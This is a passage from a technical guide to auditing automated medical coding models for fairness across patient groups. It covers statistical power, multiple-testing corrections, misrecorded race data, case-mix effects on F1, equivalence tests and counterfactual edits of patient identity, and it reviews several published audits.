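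The bootstrap is unreliable in very small groups. If a model finds a code in all ten patients who need it, every resample also has 100% recall, and the interval has no width. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, switch to a Bayesian interval when any of the counts in a comparison is below 30. By default, they treat all rates as equally likely before updating on the data. They developed the method for rates of favourable decisions, but the same calculation works for recall, where ten out of ten gives an interval from 72% to nearly 100%.

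### How many patients an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs this many notes in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the gap to detect. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 390 notes per group. If a group makes up 2.6% of patients, the test set needs 15,000 notes to include that many from the group. If the comparison group is far larger, about 200 notes from the smaller group are enough, but the test set still needs nearly 8,000. The MIMIC-III test had 45 notes from Asian patients and about 1,200 from White patients, which gave it roughly 26% power, so it would miss a real 5-point gap about three times in four.

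Recall for a single code needs even more data, because only the patients who have the code count. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, estimate the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect from n₊, the number of positive cases in the smallest group:

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n₊)

If the expected rate p is 30%, the smallest detectable gap with 100 positive cases per group is 18 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,300 positive cases per group. For a code that belongs on 2% of notes, that is about 66,000 notes per group.

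Roy and colleagues tested their audit method on models that predict disease risk, using artificial patient data for 16 diseases, so their results come from outside medical coding. The average gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the lack of significance does not show that the models worked equally well at all ages. Race had a gap of 27 points and was significant for 11 diseases. Food security had a smaller gap of 19 points but was significant for all 16, because its smallest group had 123 positive cases on average, compared with nine for race. The minimum detectable gap is only a rough guide, since its formula assumes that both groups are as small as the smallest one. Seven attributes were significant for every disease even though their average gaps were below the minimum.

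Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. Asian patients supplied 3.15% of the test notes in MIMIC-IV, and Asian patients on Medicaid supplied 0.51%, or about 170 notes if the test set was a tenth of all summaries. If the ages in this smaller group matched those of the whole test set, about 13 of its notes would come from patients under 30, and six or seven from women under 30. In Roy and colleagues' data, combinations of race and insurance had the largest gap, at 70 points. But the smallest combination had only three positive cases on average, for which the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 102 points, above the possible maximum of 100.

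Some groups are too small for even total failure to be statistically significant. If a model misses a rare code in 90% of cases overall, then in a group with 20 such cases it would miss all 20 by chance about 12% of the time. The group needs about 35 cases before missing all of them is statistically significant, which matches the limit that Ferrara and colleagues found for favourable decisions.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a test in which a planted gap of 15 points was detectable in 9% of runs when the group had five members and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group unresolved if it is too small to test, then collecting more data, pooling the group with related ones, or examining how the system makes its decisions. In an audit of a medical coder, an expert could read all 13 notes from the young Asian patients on Medicaid. This could reveal a mistake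 the model keeps repeating, though it would not give a reliable error rate.

### Testing many groups and codes

An auditor who makes 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm, even if no real gaps exist. Repeating the comparisons for each of 50 codes would produce about 38 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses many real gaps. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m, and flags every gap up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

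Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.01 or less, which leaves only the smallest. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which leaves the three smallest.

Neither correction works if the auditor looks at the results first and then tests only the largest gaps. The number of tests has to include every comparison the auditor would have reported if it had looked interesting. Roy and colleagues had not planned significance tests for combined attributes, so they described the 70-point gap without claiming it as a finding.

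### Missing and wrongly recorded ethnicity

An auditor also has to know which group each patient belongs to, and hospital records are often wrong about this. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared the records of three health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents. The records had the wrong race for up to one child in five in one system and up to one in nine in the other two. Between 2% and 10% of records listed no race.

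Random mistakes in recorded race make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, because they mix the groups together. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison of records with patients' own reports, in which the records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are Black, and a model's recall is 60% for them and 70% for everyone else. At those error rates, the 10-point gap would appear as 8.4 points. If only 2% of patients were Black, it would appear as 5.4 points, because 45% of the people recorded as Black would belong to other groups.

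Mistakes in recording ethnicity may not be random, because staff in a hurry might get it wrong and also write a poor note. Suppose that, in the hospital where 10% of patients are Black, the model's recall is 50% for Black patients whose ethnicity staff misrecord and 64% for other Black patients. The true gap is still 10 points, but the measured gap is 4.5 points.

Race and ethnicity records that are accurate enough across a region can still distort an audit of one hospital. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* examined severe complications of childbirth in Florida. Statewide, misclassification made little difference to most groups' complication rates, although it inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women. In individual hospitals, it appeared to make rates too low for all three groups examined, especially Hispanic women.

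Delays in recording patients' race can distort measured gaps between groups. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 US primary care practices. Staff often entered a patient's race only after repeated visits, and the delays differed between groups. When the researchers recalculated health disparities using only the information available at the time, errors of 10 percentage points or more were not uncommon for single practices. Estimating race from names and addresses was fairly accurate for individuals, but it did not significantly reduce the errors across all the outcomes studied. Auditors cannot estimate race this way in MIMIC because it contains no names.

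An auditor can report the error rate for patients with no recorded ethnicity as a separate group, which at least shows whether leaving them out would change the results. Where the law allows, the auditor can also check the records against another source. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* did this by linking the health records of 5.86 million patients to US Census Bureau data.

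### How case mix changes F1

A large and correctly measured gap can still arise when the model behaves identically in both groups. Let π be the prevalence of a code, meaning the share of notes that need it, and let r be the model's recall and f its false positive rate. As shares of all notes, the true positives are πr, the false negatives π(1 − r) and the false positives (1 − π)f. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

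F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.02 in each of two groups of 1,000 notes, but 20% of the notes in one group need the code and only 2% in the other.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that need the code | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 140 | 14 |
| False negatives | 60 | 6 |
| False positives | 16 | 19.6 |
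| Precision | 90% | 42% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

In both groups, the model misses the code in 30% of the notes that should have it and wrongly adds it to 2% of the notes that shouldn't. But so few notes in the low-prevalence group should have the code that the false positives outnumber the correct codes, and F1 is 27 points lower than in the other group.

The number of codes per note has a similar effect on micro-F1. White men in MIMIC-IV averaged 6.16 codes and Asian women 3.92, apparently counting only the 100 codes the models could assign. With the same recall and false positive rate as above, micro-F1 would be about 70% for the men and 64% for the women. In practice, however, the false positive rate varies between groups. In MIMIC-III, it was 2.9% for adults under 30 and 5.0% for patients aged 70 to 89. This may be why Clinical Longformer scored almost the same for Asian and White patients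 in MIMIC-IV, even though the Asian patients had fewer codes.

For a single code, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen note that needs the code scores higher than a randomly chosen note that doesn't. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and prevalence has no direct effect on it. In MIMIC-IV, GatorTron's micro-F1 was 44.3% for the youngest adults and 63.4% for patients aged 90 and over, but its AUC was 95.2% and 93.4% respectively. The model ranked young adults' notes at least as well as the oldest patients' notes, which suggests that much of the F1 gap comes from how rarely young adults need these codes and from a threshold that suits older patients better.

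AUC can't establish whether a gap between age groups is real or what causes it, because ranking may be easier in young patients. An 85-year-old's note may contain several findings that resemble heart failure but have other causes, while a healthy 25-year-old's contains few. AUC can also be high despite many false positives on rare codes, as Gan and colleagues warned.

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, rather than medical codes, using MIMIC-III data. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on prevalence, was 0.45 for Black patients and 0.62 for White patients. Black patients also died less often (9%, compared with 13% overall), which would lower their score even if the model worked equally well for them. But their AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, was lower too (0.86 against 0.89), and the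 model did significantly better on White patients in a bootstrap test. Prevalence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Comparing similar patients

The most direct way to remove case mix is to compare groups within the same code. The auditor calculates recall for each code c in each group g and then averages with the same weights w_c for every group:

standardised recall_g = Σ_c w_c × recall_gc

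Suppose a test covers two codes. The model finds the hypertension code in 90% of cases in both groups. It finds the code for where an injury occurred in 40% of cases in group A and 30% in group B. Hypertension makes up 80% of the reference codes in group A but 30% in group B. Overall recall is 80% for group A and 48% for group B, a gap of 32 points. Weighting the two codes equally gives 65% and 60%, a gap of 5 points.

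Most of the original gap was due to case mix, but the size of the standardised gap depends on the weights. It is 2 points when weighted by group A's mix of codes and 7 points when weighted by group B's. An auditor should choose the weights in advance and also report the 10-point gap on the injury code, because the weights don't affect it.

With thousands of codes, most groups will have too few cases of each. Reweighting gets around this by matching on broader features, such as age, specialty or number of conditions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reweight the whole population until it resembles the group in question, and then subtract:

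adjusted gap = score of the group − score of the reweighted population

Each patient's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same features belongs to the group. If the gap disappears, the chosen features can account for it. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US survey data, so this evidence also comes from outside medical coding. The features explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting whether people earned over $50,000, but generally not for a model predicting who had public health insurance.

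Regression can adjust for several features at once. For a medical coder, each reference code on each note could be one row of data, and the outcome would be whether the model missed it:

log-odds of a miss = constant + effect of group + effect of code + effects of other features

To turn the group effect into percentage points, the auditor uses the fitted equation to predict every row's chance of a miss, once as if all patients belonged to group A and once as if they all belonged to group B. The adjusted gap is the difference between the two average predictions. Rows from the same patient are related, so the bootstrap should again resample patients.

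None of these methods can compare patients who have no counterpart in the other group. For example, codes for complications of pregnancy cannot be used to compare men and women, and a regression that appears to make this comparison relies on its assumptions rather than on data.

### What adjustment can hide

Adjustment can remove the very unfairness an audit is looking for. Suppose a note describes a condition either clearly or vaguely. Of the patients with clear notes, 90% have the condition, and of those with vague notes, 30%. A classifier gives these notes accurate scores of 0.90 and 0.30, and with a threshold of 0.45 it assigns the code only to the clear ones. Each group has 100 patients:

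| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notes | 50 | 20 |
| Vague notes | 50 | 80 |
| Patients with the condition | 60 | 42 |
| Patients the model finds | 45 | 18 |
| Recall | 75% | 43% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

If the auditor compares clear notes with clear notes and vague notes with vague notes, the gap in recall disappears. That is the right result if the auditor wants to know whether the model treats similar notes alike. But the model still misses 57% of the group B patients who have the condition, and if their notes are vague because doctors spend less time with them, the adjustment has removed the effect of that unequal care from the comparison.

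Adjustment can also hide a gap caused by poor training. Pfohl and colleagues note that when groups differ only in their features, and the model doesn't use group membership, controlling for those features removes the gap however poor the model is. Suppose a medical coder handles drug overdoses badly because it saw few examples in training, and most overdose patients are young. If young overdose patients are compared only with older ones, the gap disappears, but a developer could still help them by adding more overdose notes to the training data.

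The number of reference codes per note is a risky feature to adjust for. If human coders omit more conditions in one group, that group's code lists are shorter partly because of the omissions, and matching on length would compare its patients with healthier patients in the other group. Adjusting for insurance type or hospital raises similar problems because these are often how some patients end up with worse care.

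An audit should therefore report the gap before and after adjustment, and list the features it adjusted for, because the unadjusted gap describes what happens to each group's records and the adjusted gap helps the developer find the cause.

### Which quantities should be equal

Researchers also disagree about which measures a fair model should equalise. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in medical models, sorts the common definitions of group fairness into three families. Independence requires a model to give positive results at the same rate in every group, which makes little sense for medical coders because some diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Separation requires equal false negative and false positive rates across groups. Sufficiency requires a model's output to be equally trustworthy in every group, which means equal precision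 or equal calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 60% of the notes it scores at 0.60 need the code.

Separation and sufficiency conflict whenever prevalence differs, as the formula for precision shows:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate but different prevalence, their precision must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or finds no true cases. In the earlier example, precision was 90% in the group with 20% prevalence and 42% in the group with 2% prevalence. To make precision equal without changing recall, the false positive rate in the low-prevalence group would have to fall from 2% to 0.16%, which would make the false positive rates unequal. More data cannot remove this conflict, although Gao and colleagues note that allowing small differences can ease it.

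The argument for equal error rates is that a statistical explanation for a missing diagnosis doesn't help the patient. Roy and colleagues give priority to missed cases when a model decides who gets extra help after leaving hospital, because the patients it misses don't get that help. For predictions of death, they prefer calibration because doctors and families use the predicted probability itself. Roller and colleagues define fairness as similar performance across groups but accept that this is often unachievable. They want developers to publish each group's results with the model, like the leaflet in a box of medicine.

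Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. They show that error rates will generally differ between groups even with the best possible predictor for each, because some groups contain more uncertain cases. Forcing the rates to match can make decisions worse. In the example with clear and vague notes, raising group B's recall from 43% to 75% would require assigning the code to 45 of the 80 vague notes. This would find about 13 more patients with the condition but wrongly label about 31 without it, and precision in group B would fall from 90% to 48%.

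Their argument assumes that the labels are correct and represent the patients who matter, as they acknowledge. In medical coding, those assumptions are often false. If the codes omit a condition more often in one group, a model trained on them can be perfectly calibrated against those codes and still reproduce the omissions. Calibration is also a weak requirement by itself, because a model that gave every patient the average risk for their group would be calibrated but useless for telling which patients in the group have the condition. Generative coders produce no scores, so only their precision can be checked, not their calibration.

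In Roy and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, recalibrating the scores separately for each group made them more accurate as probabilities, but it reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs and widened it in 28. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48 runs. With separate thresholds, an automated medical coder could give two identical notes different codes because the patients belonged to different groups.

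The practical way to test an automated medical coder is to report its false negative rate and precision for every group, and to decide before seeing the results which of these measures it has to pass.

### Showing that two groups are equivalent

Finding no significant difference between groups does not show that they are equal. To show that, an auditor has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then rule out anything larger. Selvaraj and colleagues did this in their audit of Anterior's insurance software. The same design could be used for medical coding, although the software they audited performs a different task.

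An error was any disagreement with the nurse who had reviewed the case. In 3.2% of the 7,166 cases the software had recommended approval wrongly, and in 2.8% it had sent a case for further review unnecessarily. The researchers compared the 95% confidence interval for each gap with their tolerance of 5 percentage points either way:

- If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes.
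- If the whole interval lies outside it, there is a meaningful difference.
- If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive.

They also required at least 80% power to detect a 5-point difference before accepting that a meaningful gap was absent.

| Comparison | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 100% |
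| Ages 22–50 and 51+ | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 100% |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 88% |
| Non-white and White | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 51% |

The interval for race lies just inside the tolerance, which by itself would have been enough to declare the groups equivalent. Selvaraj and colleagues instead called the result inconclusive because the test had low power. The interval's width supports their caution, since even with no true difference between the groups, an interval that wide would fall inside the tolerance only about 27% of the time.

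The 27 sets of medical guidelines had different error rates, so the researchers also ran a regression that compared patients under the same guideline. The results for sex, age and socioeconomic status barely changed. For race, the intervals now crossed the limit, and the interval was −4.72 to 5.50 points when the regression also included sex. Race was missing from the documents in 86.9% of cases, which left 164 non-white patients' cases spread over more than 20 guidelines. Those cases may not be typical either, since they include only patients whose race someone had written down.

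A medical coding audit should change several details of this analysis. The bootstrap in the regression resampled cases rather than patients, so its intervals are too narrow if some patients made several requests. A tolerance of 5 percentage points is generous when the error rate is about 6%, because one group's rate could be nearly double another's and still pass. The intervals for sex and age were much narrower than the tolerance required, but a weaker result could also have passed. Grouping everyone from 22 to 50 could hide a problem confined to adults under 30, who had the worst results in both MIMIC studies. Combining the two kinds of error could also hide a gap, so the audit should test over-coding and under-coding separately.

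Showing equivalence takes more data than detecting a difference. If F1 has a standard deviation of 25 points and the groups are truly equal, an auditor needs about 525 notes per group for an 80% chance that the interval falls within 5 points either way. Applied to the MIMIC-III results, with that assumed standard deviation and group sizes estimated from the training data, the same tolerance gives all three possible outcomes:

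| Comparison in MIMIC-III | F1 gap, in points | Approximate 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1.7 | −0.7 to 4.1 | Equivalent |
| Black and Hispanic patients | 5.7 | −1.4 to 12.8 | Inconclusive |
| Ages 90+ and 18–29 | 16.8 | 8.8 to 24.8 | Meaningful difference |

These intervals do not account for repeated admissions or case mix. The age gap is too large to be due to chance, but the youngest patients also had the most unusual codes, so the table cannot show how much of the gap would remain between young and old patients with the same conditions.

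## Whether the model responds to who the patient is

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still assign different codes when only the patient's stated identity changes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have documented depression, and a model finds the code for 80 of each. An auditor then switches the patient's stated sex in every note. The model now finds the code in 90 of the notes originally about men and 70 of those originally about women. Describing the patient as a man therefore lowers recall by 10 percentage points in both sets of notes. The original comparison did not show this because the men's notes described depression more clearly.

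A gap in accuracy between patient groups also does not show that a model responds to identity. Both MIMIC studies found the lowest F1 in adults under 30, but neither tested whether the stated age itself changed the codes the model assigned.

A counterfactual edit tests whether the model's output depends on the patient's identity. It changes the patient attributes stated in a note and leaves the clinical facts unchanged. Torres and colleagues applied the same idea to human coders, who read identical visits by different patients.

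### How to edit a note

The auditor first chooses notes that leave some room for doubt. Young and Matthews (2026) learned this from a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, in which language models rated patients' pain. The cases included the patient's own rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time, so their answers couldn't reveal any difference in how they rated patients. A coding audit that used only notes that list every diagnosis would have much the same problem.

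Next, the auditor changes one attribute everywhere it appears. A MIMIC-III summary printed by Zhang and Wang describes an "84 year old woman" but also gives her dates of birth and admission, from which a model could work out her age. Changing only the phrase would make the note contradict itself. To change a patient's sex, the auditor has to edit the header, the gendered nouns and every pronoun.

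Some auditors add a phrase instead of replacing one. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares a case that gives no social details with copies that each add one line, such as a statement that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter. This is easier to automate, but any added line can shift a model's output. In *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021), adding any of the tested ethnicities to hospital notes lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models. Comparing "Black" with "White" is therefore safer than comparing "Black" with no mention of ethnicity.

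The auditor then checks the edits. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, edited age, sex and ethnicity in 1,001 intensive-care notes from MIMIC-IV. They used a program to compare the original and edited files and confirm that only the intended words had changed. They then reviewed the notes by hand and found no errors in the demographic edits. Someone also has to read the edited notes because a file comparison cannot show whether they still make medical sense.

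### Counting the codes that change

The last step is to run the model on both versions and compare the codes. Let ŷ_ij(a) be 1 if the model assigns code j to version a of note i, and 0 if it doesn't. Over N notes:

- flip rate_j = (1/N) Σ_i |ŷ_ij(a) − ŷ_ij(b)|
- net change_j = (1/N) Σ_i [ŷ_ij(a) − ŷ_ij(b)]

The flip rate is the share of notes on which the code appears in one version but not the other. The net change accounts for direction, so gains and losses cancel out. Both should be calculated separately for each code. If each note has 14 codes and each code has an independent 2% chance of flipping, about a quarter of notes will show some change, but you can't tell from that figure which codes flipped.

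Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, becomes more common with age. In a hypothetical audit, each of 400 notes appears in three versions, which give the patient's age as 84, 54 and 83. The third version is a control, since a one-year difference from 84 should not affect this code.

| Notes | Code at 84 only | Code at 54 only | Flip rate, 84 and 54 | Flip rate, 84 and 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
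| 100 that document atrial fibrillation | 6 | 1 | 7% | 2% |
| 300 that do not | 24 | 3 | 9% | 3% |
| All 400 | 30 | 4 | 8.5% | 2.75% |

Subtracting the control leaves 5.75 points that a meaningless change of age does not explain. The net change is 6.5 points. If age had no effect, the 34 flips should split about evenly between the two columns. By the exact McNemar test, a split at least as uneven as the observed 30 to 4 would occur by chance about six times in a million.

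The model gives 24 patients an unsupported code only when they are 84 (over-coding), and it misses the documented condition in six patients only when they are 54 (under-coding).

The one-year control is needed because even a one-year difference in age can change a model's predictions. Van Aken and colleagues found that their models predicted a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74, apparently because the models had learned from each number separately and not as consecutive ages.

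Whether a code flips also depends on the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, changing the patient's age adds the code if it raises the classifier's score from 0.42 to 0.48, but not if it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.36. Where scores are available, the auditor should also report the average change in score, because changes that cause no flips now could cause them if the threshold is later lowered.

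### Changes that have nothing to do with identity

A classifier normally gives the same scores for the same text, so neutral edits provide the baseline for changes in its scores. Generative coders can give different answers for identical text, so testing them also requires repeated runs.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often language-model agents give different answers when the same case is repeated. The agents made treatment decisions rather than assigning codes. On 16 invented cases, each run ten times, the main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Because the rate varies by model and by decision,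 an auditor has to measure this baseline on the system under audit, separately for each code.

Turning off random sampling removed all disagreement among a model's own answers in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. The fourth model's answers still disagreed in 2.7% of comparisons, and those of a model hosted by an outside company disagreed in 2.3%. If the hospital's system uses random sampling, an audit with sampling turned off tests a different system from the one in use.

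Subtracting the baseline is less straightforward than it looks. Let p_a and p_b be the probabilities that the model assigns a code to the two versions of a note. Two runs of version a disagree with probability f_a = 2p_a(1 − p_a), and likewise for b. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that one run of each version will disagree with probability:

expected flip rate = (f_a + f_b)/2 + (p_a − p_b)²

Changing the patient's identity raises the disagreement rate between runs by only the square of its effect on the probability that the model assigns a code. Suppose a model assigns heart failure on 70% of runs when the patient is a man and 90% when she is a woman. Two runs of the man's note disagree 42% of the time, two runs of the woman's note 18%, and one run of each 34%. An auditor who used only the man's note as the baseline would subtract 42 from 34, get a negative number, and conclude that sex made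 no difference. Averaging the two baselines gives 30%, which leaves an excess of only 4 points. The net change, which is the difference between the two assignment rates, gives the real effect of 20 points directly.

A flip rate no higher than the baseline is therefore not evidence of fairness. The net change can also miss bias, because it is zero if a model favours women on half the notes and men on the other half. Detecting these opposite effects requires running each version of each note repeatedly.

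In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 24 decisions under different patient descriptions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed six of them, but rerunning the identical description changed five, so the six changes are weak evidence of bias. They later found extra wording in one step of the reference prompt, which made even that comparison unreliable.

### Edits that break the note

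Editing a patient's description can make the text contradict itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a sentence such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of medical exam questions. One question already began with a 25-year-old woman, so with this sentence added it described two different patients. The model changed its answer to that question for four of the six descriptions. These changes are weak evidence that the model responds to race or sex, because it was unclear which patient the question was about.

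Sex is the hardest attribute to edit cleanly. If a note describes a hysterectomy or a pregnancy, changing "woman" to "man" also changes how a reader interprets the clinical facts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) avoids this by swapping the patient's gender only in cases that don't mention sex-specific conditions or organs, menstruation or pregnancy. An auditor who does the same should report the exclusions, because the results won't apply to maternity or gynaecology notes.

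However, the exclusion should not become a rule that men never need such codes. A transgender man can have a cervix or be pregnant, and a coder that drops a documented condition because the header lists the patient as male has made an error. Van Aken and colleagues found only seven notes in their training data that described a patient as transgender. An auditor would need to write realistic notes for this group, because automatic swaps will not produce them.

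Changing a patient's age can make a note impossible or implausible in less obvious ways. For example, a 25-year-old cannot have had a heart bypass 30 years ago and is unlikely to have dementia. Changing the age by ten or fifteen years is usually safer than changing it by fifty, but it tests a smaller difference.

### When a code should depend on identity

Some codes should change when the patient's details change, so a change in them may show that the model is following the coding rules. ICD-10-CM has separate body-mass-index codes for children and adults, and specific codes for supervising pregnancy in patients aged 35 or over. It also has a code for insufficient health insurance coverage, so adding "uninsured" to a note can justify a new code.

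For most diagnoses, whether a model can legitimately use a patient's age or sex depends on its task. Van Aken and colleagues studied models that predict a patient's final diagnoses from the notes written at admission. One of their models gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which the researchers consider medically plausible. A doctor may also reasonably suspect atrial fibrillation more strongly in an 84-year-old with an irregular pulse than in a 24-year-old with one. A coder should not make that inference, even if it is likely to be correct, because the code needs a documented diagnosis.

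Training on hospital codes can still reward such guesses. If atrial fibrillation is recorded more often for older patients in hospital documents the model never sees, a model that guesses the code from age will sometimes match the reference and raise its F1. A counterfactual edit can reveal that the model relies on age, but an accuracy score counts these matches as correct.

The auditor should list the acceptable changes before running the model, because it is easy to invent a medical reason for almost any difference afterwards. Bellibatlu and colleagues specified in advance which attributes could justifiably affect which decisions, and in which direction.

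### Clues that remain in the text

Deleting a patient's stated attributes does not stop a model from responding to the patient's identity. The 25-year-old woman in the exam question took only one medication, an oral contraceptive. Removing "woman" and "her" would still leave a strong clue to her sex. Removing the drug too would delete a clinical fact, and long-term use of hormonal contraceptives has its own ICD-10-CM code.

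Names, postcodes and the way staff write can also carry information about the patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that race can be detected in clinical notes even after explicit mentions of it are removed. In a small sample of MIMIC-III notes, Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, found the word "refused" about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients.

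Because of these clues, a counterfactual edit tests only whether the model responds to the stated label. If an auditor changes "Black" to "White" and the codes stay the same, the model may be ignoring race, or it may be responding to clues that the edit left in place.

Testing another kind of cue gives a partial check. Young and Matthews ran their pain cases once with race and sex stated and once with only a name, using several names for each group. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man could have mistaken the effect of one name for an effect of race. Auditors who use MIMIC would have to insert invented names.

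### Early tests on diagnosis prediction

*Metamorphic Testing for Robustness and Fairness Evaluation* is one of the few studies that have tested medical coders in this way. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks and applies to coding only by analogy.

Van Aken and colleagues studied the closest of these tasks in 2021. They edited age, gender and ethnicity in 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes and recorded how the predicted probability of each diagnosis changed. They did not score the predictions against the hospital's diagnoses, because those might contain the same biases. Their three models had nearly identical accuracy, with areas under the ROC curve between 82.8% and 83.8%, but responded very differently to the edits. PubMedBERT, the most accurate by a small margin, was also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. When the note described the patient as African American, PubMedBERT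 raised the probability of hypertension and drug abuse, while CORe and BioBERT lowered the probability of many diagnoses.

The models shared a design and differed only in their pretraining text. Choosing a coder by its overall score could therefore introduce a dependence on patient identity that the score does not measure. However, the study averaged probabilities over thousands of notes and set no threshold, so it cannot show how many patients would have received a different list of diagnoses.

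### The ClinicalBERT audit

Soetan's 2026 audit tested ClinicalBERT, a language model that developers can train further to assign codes. ClinicalBERT was trained to predict hidden words in MIMIC-III notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted each of eight combinations of race and sex, and hid one word. Soetan then compared the probability the model gave particular words with the probability it gave them for a White man. In one sentence, a patient "became [hidden word]" when staff tried to move them, and "agitated" was one of the words tested.

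The model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black men and women. Soetan then compared each significant difference between groups with the difference in how often the words appear in real notes about those groups. In 21 of 32 cases the two differences went in opposite directions, and Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates these biases rather than copying them from its training data.

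The published figures do not support that conclusion well. The tables list 17 significant results, not 32, and the correction for multiple testing seems to cover only those 17. The word lists have 17 entries and seven groups are compared with White men, so there could have been 119 tests. With 119 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would leave three significant results: "requested" for Black men, "requested" for Black women, and "agreed" for Black women.

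The word counts are also very small. Every frequency for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 words, and every one for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, which suggests samples of about 2,400 and 2,100 words. The same reasoning gives about 13,000 words for Black patients. "Agitated" would appear six times in their notes, compared with 5.7 times at the rate for White patients. Under Soetan's rule, that difference of less than one word is enough for the model's lower probability of "agitated" for Black patients to count as contradicting its training data.

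The audit still provides reasonable evidence that the stated race changes some of ClinicalBERT's word predictions. It did not test ICD codes, and it does not show whether the associations would persist after further training on coded notes.

### Audits of newer language models

Three audits of newer language models varied the patient's identity in clinical questions, and their results seem to conflict. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues gave six models 150 exam questions, each with six combinations of patient race and sex. Of the 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer given when the question described no patient.

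The 20.3% figure has no baseline. The models sampled their answers at random, so an answer could change between runs of the same question, and other models have disagreed with themselves about as often on other tasks. The researchers recorded ten runs of each question but did not report a baseline from them. The broken cases also added changes unrelated to bias. The separate rates for the six models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Every model answered the same number of questions, so this average would be 20.3% if the rates measured the same thing as the overall figure.

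Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, examined explanations instead of answers. They changed only the pronouns in about 2,000 medical questions, kept the facts that physicians had marked as decisive, and measured how similar GPT-4.1's reasoning was across versions. The average similarity was about 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning. In the least similar pairs, the model sometimes emphasised different symptoms or left out a diagnostic step while giving the same diagnosis. This could matter for coders that print a justification for a human reviewer. But the explanations would also differ somewhat if the model answered an identical question twice, and 0.85 is hard to interpret without that comparison.

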